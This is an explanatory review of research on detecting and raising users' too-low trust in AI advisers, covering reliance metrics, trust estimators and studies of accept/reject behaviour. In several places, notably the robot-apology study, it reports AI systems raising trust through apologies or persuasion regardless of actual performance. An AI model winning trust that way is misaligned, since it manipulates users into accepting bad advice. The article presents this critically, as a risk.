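# How AI systems can raise user trust that is too low, and the risks of doing so

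## What it means for trust in an AI system to be too low

An AI system might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, give a loan officer a credit score, or propose an answer to a student's science question. The person can usually accept or ignore the advice, and trust influences that choice. In research on how people work with AI, trust means a user's belief that the system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trust is too low when it is lower than the system's performance on the task warrants, which leads users to reject good advice.

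Designers can try to raise trust that is too low by having the system give reasons, show how confident it is, or apologise after an error. But users may then start accepting the system's wrong advice along with its right advice, or the system may win their trust by means unrelated to its quality. Higher trust therefore does not guarantee that users will accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For that reason, much of the research aims at this behaviour, which is called *appropriate reliance*.

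### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this field predates modern AI and comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). After reviewing decades of work on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, they defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is essential to the definition and means that the person must have something to lose. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) point out that someone who already knows the answer does not depend on the AI, so a researcher learns very little by asking that person whether they trust it.

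Lee and See treat trust as an attitude towards a system. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Reliance* is that behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system, namely how well it performs the task at hand. Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change while the other two stay the same.

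If a vendor redesigns the screen of a diagnosis assistant without changing the model, a doctor may well trust the tool more even though its diagnoses are no better. Jacovi and colleagues also use the example of a polished interface, and they cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

Suppose the vendor improves the model without telling users. The tool is now more trustworthy, but a doctor who stopped opening it last month has no way of knowing. Lee and See describe this pattern in industrial control, where operators' trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable. They suggest this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automation work.

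People's reliance on an AI system can change even when their trust in it does not. A doctor on a busy shift may skip an AI tool because opening it takes too long. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that operators with high confidence in themselves and low trust in the automation leaned towards manual control, so two people who trust a machine equally may use it differently. People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

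So a rejected recommendation does not prove that trust is low, and a rise in acceptance does not prove that trust has risen.

### Too low compared with what

Lee and See plot a user's trust in a system against the system's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, and they call this match *calibration*. They call trust above the diagonal overtrust and trust below it distrust, although *undertrust* is less ambiguous because later authors use "distrust" for something else.

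Lee and See add two properties of trust that a single point on that graph doesn't show, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user whose trust has poor resolution trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one. Specificity is whether a user trusts particular functions at particular times, or the system as a whole.

Whether trust is too low depends on the task, which matters a lot for anyone who wants to raise it. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of skin conditions and 55% of heart conditions, and a doctor trusts it moderately on both. That trust might look about right on average, but it is too low for skin conditions and too high for heart conditions. A message that raised the doctor's trust for both would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

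There is also the matter of where trust comes from. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Their test is a thought experiment that a laboratory could actually run:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change how good the system really is, by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

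How much a user's trust changes when the system gets better or worse indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Trust based on an attractive interface stays the same when the underlying model gets worse. Such trust may still be at the right level, because a good system can also have an attractive interface, but then the user avoids problems only by luck.

This gives two separate standards, one for the level of trust and one for its cause. An intervention can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, a friendlier tone might raise a user's trust to the level the system deserves without making the user any better able to notice if the system later got worse.

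Jacovi and colleagues apply the same distinction to distrust, which they call warranted when it stems from the system's inability to do the job. They also separate distrust from a lack of trust, since a user who distrusts a system believes that it may not act in their interest. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) offers some empirical support for this separation. In the study, 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them on the questionnaire that researchers use most often. The ratings fitted two separate factors better than a single scale from distrust to trust. A newcomer who has no opinion of a system and an experienced user who is suspicious of it may therefore both report little trust but need quite different treatment.

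### Three sources of low trust

Some people are reluctant to use algorithms in general. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They also mention research in which people left automated aids unused more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids, which suggests that people's stated preferences may not reveal their reluctance. Familiarity with automation seems to reduce this reluctance. In one comparison Lee and See describe, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

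Other people have had a bad experience with the particular system. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known work on this. It gave the name *algorithm aversion* to people's tendency to choose human forecasters over statistical algorithms that predict more accurately. People were especially averse after watching the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The term therefore covers both a standing preference for humans and a reaction to error, which are worth telling apart. The algorithms were also statistical forecasters, so the size of the effect may differ for a conversational assistant that someone uses every day.

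Lee and See's review helps to explain why a bad experience can have a lasting effect on trust. Trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour more than its average behaviour. Poor reliability at the start keeps trust down even after reliability improves. A small fault with unpredictable results can hurt trust more than a large but consistent one, because people can learn to work around a consistent fault. A user who distrusts a system also stops using it and so sees little of what it can do, which gives trust little chance to grow.

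The remaining source of low trust is a sound judgement that the system is weak at the task. This is warranted distrust, and it doesn't need repair. Jacovi and colleagues argue that if a system cannot do what users need, its developer should want them to distrust it on that point. The remedy for the weakness is a better system or a different one. A message that persuaded such a user to trust the system would do harm.

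Only general reluctance and a bad experience, then, can call for a *trust-raising intervention*, meaning anything an AI system says or does to raise trust judged too low. A bad experience does not always call for one, because errors are also evidence about the system. A user who sees a system fail four times in ten attempts, and trusts it less afterwards, has learned something true about it. The experience calls for an intervention only if the user's trust has dropped further than the system's record justifies, and judging that requires evidence of how the system performs on the task.

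### Counting both kinds of mistake

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) measure reliance by having a user answer a question alone, see the AI's recommendation, and then give a final answer. The user then learns the correct answer and rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They count only the cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. When the two agree, users almost always keep their answer, so those cases show little about reliance.

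In a hypothetical example, a user answers a series of two-option questions and initially disagrees with the AI on 100 of them. The AI is right on 70 of those and wrong on 30. The user accepts 28 of the correct recommendations and 3 of the wrong ones.

| | AI right (70 cases) | AI wrong (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the advice | 28 | 3 |
| User keeps their own answer | 42 | 27 |

*Under-reliance* is the share of correct recommendations that the user rejects, here 42 out of 70, or 60%. *Over-reliance* is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, here 3 out of 30, or 10%. Because each question has only two options, the user's first answer must be right whenever the AI is wrong. The user therefore ends with 28 + 27 = 55 correct answers, compared with 30 if they had ignored the AI.

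*Total inappropriate reliance* is the sum of the two rates, here 70%. It tracks whether the user treats good and bad advice differently. The user in the example accepts 40% of the correct recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones, a gap of 30 points, and the total is 100 minus that gap. A user who tossed a coin would accept about half of each and score about 100%. A user scores above 100% by accepting wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. Because the two percentages have different denominators, their sum is not the share of cases that went wrong, which is 45 out of 100 here.

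Users whose trust is too low can be expected to show high under-reliance and low over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason found a similar pattern among doctors who diagnosed cases from written symptoms with a simulated AI assistant. The doctors rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower.

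Nobody assigned the doctors these trust levels, so the figures show that trust and reliance are correlated, but not how much of the difference trust causes. Less trusting doctors missed out on more good advice, and doctors who were not highly trusting accepted less bad advice. Raising trust to recover the 42 correct recommendations in the table could also lead users to accept bad advice in the 27 cases where they were right to refuse it.

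### Machines that repair trust

Concern about undertrust goes back to the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to accidents in which operators disregarded information from their control systems. These accidents led to training and simulation programmes meant to raise operators' trust, so people were responsible for correcting it. Lee and See (2004) likewise advise designers and trainers to show the system's past performance, simplify its algorithms and teach operators how reliable it is. The first item on their list is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

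The idea that the machine itself might correct a user's trust came later. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, trace the first research attention to a 2015 robotics paper, and credit de Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018), in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'*, with the framework for putting the idea into practice. De Visser and colleagues argued that people were moving from using computers as tools towards something more like a relationship with autonomous systems that act on their behalf. They proposed designing these systems to build trust and repair it after a failure, as people in a working relationship do.

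Pak and Rovira define *trust repair* as an act by an autonomous system to enhance a person's trust in response to a violation, which is anything the system did, intentionally or not, that lowered that trust. The definition does not require that the person's trust should have been higher. Pak and Rovira openly treat repair as an attempt at persuasion. A system can persuade people whose low trust is justified as well as people who should trust it more, so deciding whether trust is too low requires a separate standard.

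One way to supply it is to treat the apology or explanation as the third of four steps. The system, or the people who run it, must first *detect* from what a user reports or does that the user's trust is low. They must then *decide* whether it is too low, given how well the system performs this task. Only then do they *respond*, with reasons, a display of confidence, a repair message or more control for the user. Finally, they *test* the result by counting both columns of the table again. A designer who skips the decision will eventually argue with users who had good reason to refuse. A designer who skips the test, or counts only the left-hand column, will see users accept more correct advice but won't know what happened in the other 30 cases.

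## Detecting that a user's trust is low

An AI system has to infer a user's trust from what the user reports, does or writes, and all of these have causes other than trust.

| Signal | What it measures | What it costs | What else could cause the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | Stated trust at that moment | A short interruption each time | Mood, or a habit of giving low ratings |
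| Questionnaire | Stated trust in several respects | A dozen or so answers, too many to repeat during a task | Personality, or opinions about AI in general |
| Acceptance or rejection | Reliance on one recommendation | Almost nothing, since software can log it | Wrong advice, or a user who knows the answer |
| Response time | How long the user took | Almost nothing | A hard problem, a heavy workload or a distraction |
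| Physiological measures | Arousal, gaze or brain activity | Equipment, and the user's consent to monitoring | Stress, effort or interest in the task |
| What the user writes | Visible doubts, corrections and requests for evidence | Analysis of private text | A mistake by the AI, or a careful user |

### Asking the user

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications use them. The most common questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Some researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 into one score, which loses the distinction between trust and distrust, while others keep separate scores. In more than half of publications, researchers also change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, for example from "the system"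 to "the artificial intelligence", and they rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro and Veltri, 2025) presents a trust questionnaire designed specifically for language models and validated on 1,000 people in the United States. Trust was higher among extraverts and people open to new experience, and lower among neurotic people and those who had never used a language model. A low score may therefore reflect the respondent's personality or inexperience more than anything the system did.

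Questionnaires also work poorly during a task. *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust* (Li, Alsaid and colleagues, 2020) argues that rating scales have major limitations when people and machines interact continuously. A single question is quicker, but it captures less of a complex attitude, and its wording affects what it measures. "How much do you trust this assistant to help with this task?" measures trust in the assistant in general, while "How likely is this answer to be right?" measures trust in one answer. A user could reasonably give the assistant a high rating and the answer a low one.

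Asking about trust might also change how people behave. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by asking only some participants to rate their trust after every problem. Under-reliance was 40.7% with the question and 42.0% without it, and over-reliance was 34.8% with it and 37.2% without. The question made little difference to reliance, at least among paid participants, but people at work may have less patience for it.

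People's reports can also differ from their behavior, so a trust rating is useful for detection only if it helps predict the user's next decision. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people handle false statements by language models, some participants said they checked the output completely and yet accepted its summaries uncritically. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a different mismatch in a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, where information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

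### What a trust rating says about the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason tested this. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice with a stated confidence, gave a final answer, received feedback and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The rating covered everything they had seen so far, so the rating after one problem measures the trust they bring to the next.

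Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. Without help, the laypeople got 67% right and the doctors 74%. For each problem, the program that simulated the AI drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% and then made the recommendation correct with that probability. This well-calibrated version was right 71% of the time. A second, overconfident version stated more confidence than its accuracy justified and was right 64% of the time. Thirty laypeople worked with each version, and all 20 doctors worked with the well-calibrated one.

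Srinivasan and Thomason then grouped the initial disagreements by the last trust rating. Across these groups, the correlation between trust and the share of recommendations that participants accepted ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 in the three settings. Trust's correlation with over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, and with under-reliance from −0.74 to −0.90. Under-reliance was highest at ratings below 5. Consistent with this, the doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

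These correlations overstate how well trust predicts a single decision. Averaging all the decisions at each trust level removes most of the variation between individual decisions before the correlation is calculated. Pooling the participants also mixes changes in one person's trust with lasting differences between people, since someone who always gives low ratings may also always prefer their own answer. A low rating does make a rejection more likely, but doctors with low trust still accepted 32% of the correct diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with.

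### Inferring trust from behaviour

Few products can ask for a rating after every answer. Logging whether users accept the advice is much easier, but the doctors' figures show that a single rejection is weak evidence of low trust. Suppose the AI is right in 500 cases where a doctor first disagrees with it, and the doctor's trust is low in 100 of them. At the rates above, the doctor rejects 68 correct diagnoses when trust is low and 160 when it isn't. Only 68 of the 228 rejections, or 30%, involve low trust, so a system that treated every rejection as a sign of low trust would usually be wrong.

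Response time is just as easy to log and even harder to interpret. A long pause could mean doubt, but it could also reflect workload or inattention. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, treated slow responses as a sign of workload, citing earlier research that linked the two. They also excluded participants who had taken more than about 40 seconds over any response, suspecting that they weren't paying attention. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study in which people rated their trust after each exchange while writing with a language model, suggests typing delays, editing pauses, dwell time and eye gaze as less intrusive measures for future research, though a pause in writing may only mean that the person is thinking about the next sentence.

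Physiological measures of trust are also hard to use. Scharowski and colleagues mention brain-imaging studies that link trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss, but brain imaging isn't a practical way to measure the trust of a user at a desk. Heart rate and skin conductance are easier to record, but a difficult task can raise both, and European law restricts the use of such data to infer emotions in workplaces and schools.

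A system needs only a microphone to look for signs of low trust in a user's speech. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech*, could tell from people's speech which type of virtual assistant they were using with up to 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The useful features had earlier helped to identify speech directed at infants and non-native speakers. However, the type of assistant was only a stand-in for trust, and people may also speak slowly and clearly because a room is noisy. Velner, Truong and Evers (2021) list other possible cues in speech, including response length, turn-taking and emphasis.

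### Estimating trust from the AI's record

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer their participants' ratings from the history of the interaction. One of their estimators starts at zero and moves up when the AI is right and down when it is wrong:

τ₀ = 0

τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r)τₜ₋₁

Here τₜ is the estimated trust after problem t, on a scale from −1 to 1. The value of aₜ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so 2aₜ − 1 equals +1 or −1. The constant r sets how much the latest result counts.

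For example, suppose r is 0.3 and the AI is right twice and then wrong. The estimate rises to 0.30 and then to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51. After the error it falls to −0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.057, so one error removes nearly all the trust gained from the two successes. This fits the common observation that recent errors greatly reduce trust.

Another version multiplies each step by the AI's stated confidence, so a confident error lowers the trust estimate more. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried estimating trust from the AI's accuracy over the last five problems, from the gap between the AI's accuracy and the user's own, and with a linear regression that predicted how each interaction would change trust. They fit the estimators on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30, which contained 900 interactions.

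| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy over the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.248 | 0.500 |
| Smoothed outcomes (the formula above) | 0.434 | 0.447 |
| Smoothed outcomes, weighted by confidence | 0.430 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression | 0.509 | 0.498 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines *precision*, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of real cases that it finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a detector scores well only if both are high.

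In a hypothetical set of 200 interactions, the user's trust is low in 40. A detector flags 40 interactions, but trust is low in only 20 of those. Its precision and recall are both 20 out of 40, so its F1 is 0.50. None of the five estimators had a higher F1. The detector misses 20 interactions in which the user may need help, and it raises 20 false alarms. If the system responds to every alarm by arguing for its recommendation, half the time it does so with users whose trust was adequate or already too high.

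Accuracy would hide this failure, because the detector classifies 160 of the 200 interactions correctly, or 80%, the same as a detector that never raised an alarm. Its F1 of 0.50 is still better than chance in this example. Flagging 40 interactions at random would find, on average, 8 of the 40 real cases, for an F1 of about 0.20.

Three of the five estimators use only the AI's results and stated confidence. Two people who watch the same sequence of right and wrong answers therefore get the same estimate, even if one reports a trust of 3 and the other 8. This is a serious flaw for detecting undertrust, because the people who most need their trust raised are those who distrust an AI despite its good record, and these estimators predict high trust when the record is good. They also require someone to establish whether the AI was right each time. Participants in the experiment learned this immediately,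 but in practice a doctor may wait weeks for the answer or never get it.

Srinivasan and Thomason's successful interventions relied on the trust that participants reported, so their results don't show that the interventions would work if trust were inferred instead.

### Treating trust as a hidden state

An older approach from control engineering does use the user's behaviour. Akash and colleagues modelled trust with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical framework for choosing actions when the state that matters is hidden and must be inferred from indirect evidence. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

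Their participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen in three missions of 15 buildings each. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search always took 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present. The robot was right 70% of the time. The most basic display showed the robot's finding and recommendation. A medium level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and a high level added both the bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

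The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. It uses acceptance as evidence of trust and response time as evidence of workload. Akash and colleagues fitted it to data from 196 participants. For trust, a program using the model works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability that the user's trust is high. The fitted value for a new user was 87%.
2. It chooses how much information to display with the robot's recommendation.
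3. It predicts how trust will change, given that display, the recommendation and whether the robot's last recommendation was right.
4. It observes whether the user follows the recommendation, updates the probability, and returns to step 2 for the next building.

The update in step 4 uses Bayes' rule. For each trust state, the program multiplies the predicted probability of that state by the probability that a user in that state would react as this user did. It then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

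Suppose the program predicts an 84% chance of high trust and the user rejects the advice. In the fitted model, users reject 2.1% of recommendations when their trust is high and 99.7% when it is low. Multiplying each rate by the predicted chance of that trust level gives 0.84 × 0.021 = 0.018 for high trust and 0.16 × 0.997 = 0.160 for low trust. The new probability of high trust is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.160), or about 10%.

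Akash and colleagues measured success by the seconds that users lost through the armour they chose and the time they took to decide, with an adjustable weight between the two. In step 2, the program uses this measure to estimate how well each display would work over the rest of the mission for each possible user state. It averages these estimates, weighted by the current probability of each state, and selects the display with the best average. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the user's state will become fully visible after the next step.

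The program never showed the thermal images when correct decisions and speed counted equally, because the images took too long to study. When correct decisions counted for much more, it showed the images to users who very probably had high trust, so that they would check the robot's advice instead of simply following it. The same program can therefore guard against overtrust as well as undertrust, depending on what the designer rewards. With equal weights, it also tried to increase trust whenever the robot recommended heavy armour, since wearing it needlessly added only four seconds, but the target there was to save time, not to make trust appropriate.

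Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive displays on two new groups of 100 and 97 people. Both the quality and the speed of decisions fell between those for the fixed low and fixed high displays. Showing the thermal images every time led to the best decisions, but they were slow. Adapting to estimated trust therefore let designers trade accuracy for speed, but it didn't improve on giving everyone all the information when accuracy was the priority.

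There is also reason to doubt that the hidden state is trust. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to behaviour alone, and in the fitted model low trust is almost the same as rejecting the robot's advice. If a participant sees a gunman in a thermal image and overrides the robot's mistaken advice to wear light armour, the model would classify their trust as low, although they may trust the robot as much as before and have only caught an error. In most conditions, the high level of information was the most likely to move users from "high trust" to "low trust". Akash and colleagues attribute this to the images helping people avoid following faulty recommendations.

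### Reading trust from conversation

Chatbot users' replies show more than whether they accept or reject an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 assistant answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two collections of real conversations. A language model labelled each message as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?"), challenging it by disputing it or proposing a correction, or none of these. Of the 368,644 messages that responded to something checkable, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

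A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in samples of 200 each. These figures estimate precision. Recall is unknown, so the model may have missed many other checks and challenges. Biswas and Lin also say that the labels describe visible acts, not private trust. Someone who looks up the answer elsewhere and then continues the conversation counts as accepting it. The study left out answers that received no reply, so it omits users who gave up in disgust and left.

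Doubt in a message may also have more to do with the task than with the assistant. Biswas and Lin looked at the tenth of longer conversations in which users checked and challenged answers most. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help but 5.2% of those about writing. Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference shrank to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method, so most of the apparent persistence came from differences between conversations. A challenge is therefore weak evidence that this user's trust has just fallen, and a detector would need to know how often the user normally questions answers on that kind of task.

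Other researchers have language models score trust directly. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes VizTrust, a tool that Xin Wang of Binghamton University and colleagues presented in 2025. One language model talks to the user, and after every turn others score the user's apparent trust in its competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability. A dashboard plots these scores alongside measures of emotion, politeness and engagement. Designers can see at which turn trust seemed to change, which a questionnaire at the end would not show. But the engagement measure treats longer messages as a sign of openness, and an annoyed user may write a long message to explain what the assistant got wrong. The article gives no figures on how closely the scores match users' own ratings.

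A simpler method is to give a language model the whole conversation and ask it to rate, from 0 to 5, how trustworthy the chatbot seems to the user. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) includes this among its prompts. Such scores may be unreliable. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three language models rated the trustworthiness of AI-written explanations. Two models' ratings were closely correlated (0.86), but the third's had almost no correlation with either. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with those of human participants. This evidence is indirect, because judging an explanation is a different task from inferring a user's trust, but it suggests that designers should compare a model's scores with users' own ratings before acting on them.

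What the user distrusts also matters. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) uses language models to classify Reddit posts, with separate categories for distrust based on personal experience, media reports and opinions of the companies responsible. A user who dislikes how a company handles data may still consider its chatbot accurate, and explaining the chatbot's latest answer would not address that concern. *DialToM* (2026) tests how well language models track what the speakers in a dialogue think and feel, and it defines trust as the strength of the rapport between them. Applied to an AI adviser, that definition would miss the distrust of a user who enjoys talking to an assistant but would never take its medical advice.

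An assistant that suspects low trust could also ask about it. Li and colleagues proposed measuring trust by asking open-ended questions in conversation, with follow-up questions to clarify the answers. They suggested basing the questions on the wording of established questionnaires. This takes more of the user's time than a rating, but the user can explain why they distrust the assistant. A doctor might reply that the assistant missed two drug interactions last week, which someone can check against the assistant's record.

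## Deciding whether low trust is a mistake

A low trust rating can't show whether the user is mistaken. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that this takes independent evidence of how well the system performs. Without such evidence, a message may raise trust that should have stayed low. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) had people play a search-and-rescue game with a robot. After each of ten rounds, players chose whether to add the robot's finds to the team's score, without seeing what those finds were worth. In one version, the finds would have lowered the team's score in every round. The robot began apologising after the third round, and the number of players who accepted its finds rose from 10 to 18. In another version, the robot earned points every round but began warning that it would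 do badly, and the number who accepted fell from 23 to 13. These results are preliminary, and players learned to ignore the messages after about two rounds, but the apologies raised trust and the warnings lowered it regardless of the robot's performance.

Deciding whether to raise trust therefore requires estimating how likely the AI is to be right on the case at hand and, though this is easier to forget, how likely the user is to be right.

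### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability a and the user with probability h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one gives no hint about the other. They can disagree in only two ways:

- The AI is right and the user is wrong, with probability a(1 − h).
- The AI is wrong and the user is right, with probability (1 − a)h.

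The chance that the AI is right, given that they disagree, is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h]

On the science questions in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, h was 67% for laypeople and a was 71% for the well-calibrated AI. The first probability is then 0.71 × 0.33 = 0.234 and the second is 0.29 × 0.67 = 0.194, so the AI is right in about 55% of disagreements. For the overconfident AI, which was 64% accurate, the figure is about 47%. Srinivasan and Thomason report the accuracies but not these percentages, which come from putting the accuracies into the formula. The same is true of the other calculations from their data below.

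A user who distrusted the 64% AI and always kept their own answer would therefore have done slightly better than one who always accepted the AI's answer. Raising that user's trust in all of the AI's answers would have made their own answers worse. Even with the 71% AI, always accepting its answer would have improved a typical user's accuracy by only four points.

The conclusion changes when the AI's chance of being right is known for each question. The AI's confidence can replace *a* in the formula if it is well calibrated. The table shows the results for a typical participant and for someone who knows the subject much better.

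| AI's chance of being right on this question | AI right in a disagreement, if the user is right 67% of the time | AI right in a disagreement, if the user is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 14% |
| 71% | 55% | 21% |
| 80% | 66% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 68% |

When the AI is 90% confident, a typical participant who rejects its advice is probably making a mistake, since the AI is right in about 82% of such disagreements. When it is 60% confident, the same participant should usually keep their own answer. Whether rejecting advice is a mistake therefore has to be judged case by case. Because the simulated AI's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 95%, a participant who switched to its answer only when its confidence exceeded 67% could expect to get about 76% of the questions right, which is better than the user or the AI alone.

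This depends on the displayed confidence matching the system's actual accuracy. When the overconfident version displayed 90% confidence, it was right only about 77% of the time on average, which lowers the 82% to about 62%.

The user's side of the comparison matters just as much. In the right-hand column, advice given with 90% confidence is no better than a coin toss. People's strengths also vary from case to case. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an image-classification task in which people did better than the AI on some images and worse on others. A user whose trust hasn't changed can therefore make a sensible rejection in one case and a mistaken one in the next. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls the first correct self-reliance and the second incorrect self-reliance. Telling them apart in a log of rejections requires knowing the right answers.

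In practice, the user's errors and the AI's are often not independent, because both may get a hard question wrong. Independence was a reasonable assumption for Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI, whose errors were random. If errors overlap, the percentages in the table change. But when a question has two options, the AI is still right in more than half of disagreements exactly when it is more accurate than the user on that kind of question, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect which of them is more accurate.

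With more than two options, the user and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study were right 74% of the time with four options, and the AI was right 71% of the time. Again assuming independent errors, the doctor would be right in about 48% of disagreements, the AI in 41% and neither in 11%. So before anything is known about the particular patient, it is reasonable for a doctor to lean towards their own diagnosis.

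*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a task in which people were right 24.6% of the time on their own and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with AI support. Low trust would lead to many avoidable errors in that task. But participants recovered from at most 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions under any form of support, so encouraging them to rely on it more would lead to errors too.

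### Estimating the user's chance of being right

The simplest way to estimate a user's accuracy is to ask how sure they are, but people's confidence can be a poor guide. In a small study, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, found no significant correlation between participants' confidence and their accuracy. They built a method that estimates accuracy from how a person makes decisions. Participants used five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

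1. The participant makes 20 predictions without help.
2. A program fits a set of if–then rules to those predictions, and the participant edits any rule that doesn't match how they decided.
3. For a new case, the program finds the ten most similar cases with known answers and uses the rules to guess what the participant would have predicted for each.
4. It estimates the participant's chance of being right from how many of those ten guesses are correct, giving more weight to closer matches.

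The weight of each similar case is w = 2 / (2 + d), where d is its distance from the new case. A case the participant would have got right adds w + (1 − w)/2 to the total, one they would have got wrong adds (1 − w)/2, and the program divides the total by ten. If all ten cases are at distance 2, w is 0.5, and a participant who would have got eight right has an estimated accuracy of (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10, or 65%. This is lower than 80% because the formula moves the estimate closer to 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, when the cases are less similar. If the AI's calibrated confidence on the new case were 60%, the method would favour the participant.

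Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 people. The correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.48, so the estimates were useful but far from precise. In cases that only the person or only the AI got right, the method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that favoured the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

In the main experiment, with 289 valid participants, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of using the estimates. One group saw the estimated chances that they and the AI were right. A second group had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation whenever their own estimated chance was higher than the AI's. For the third group, the program hid the recommendation in those cases and showed only an explanation.

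These groups were right 75% to 77% of the time. The AI alone was right 70% of the time, and unaided participants and those who saw only the AI's confidence were each right 72% of the time. The improvement over the confidence-only group was clearly significant only for participants who sometimes had to answer first.

Almost all of the benefit came when the AI was wrong. When it was right, none of the three groups agreed with it significantly more often than the group that saw only its confidence. The method reduced overtrust, but the experiment gives little evidence that it corrects undertrust. Ma and colleagues suggest there wasn't much undertrust to correct, because unaided participants already reached the AI's answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was right. Hiding recommendations may even have created undertrust. When the AI was right but not confident, participants in the group with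 hidden recommendations did worse than those who saw only the AI's confidence, perhaps because they had got used to working without the AI.

Ma and colleagues also warn that if the program underestimates someone's ability, it may lead them to accept wrong advice on a case they would have got right alone. Of the 59 participants who saw their own estimate, five said they lost confidence when it was low, and 14 doubted that the program could judge their ability at all. They tested only laypeople on a low-stakes task with five facts per case, and it is unclear whether 20 decisions and a few rules could capture how a doctor reads a scan.

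### Cues triggered by a mismatch

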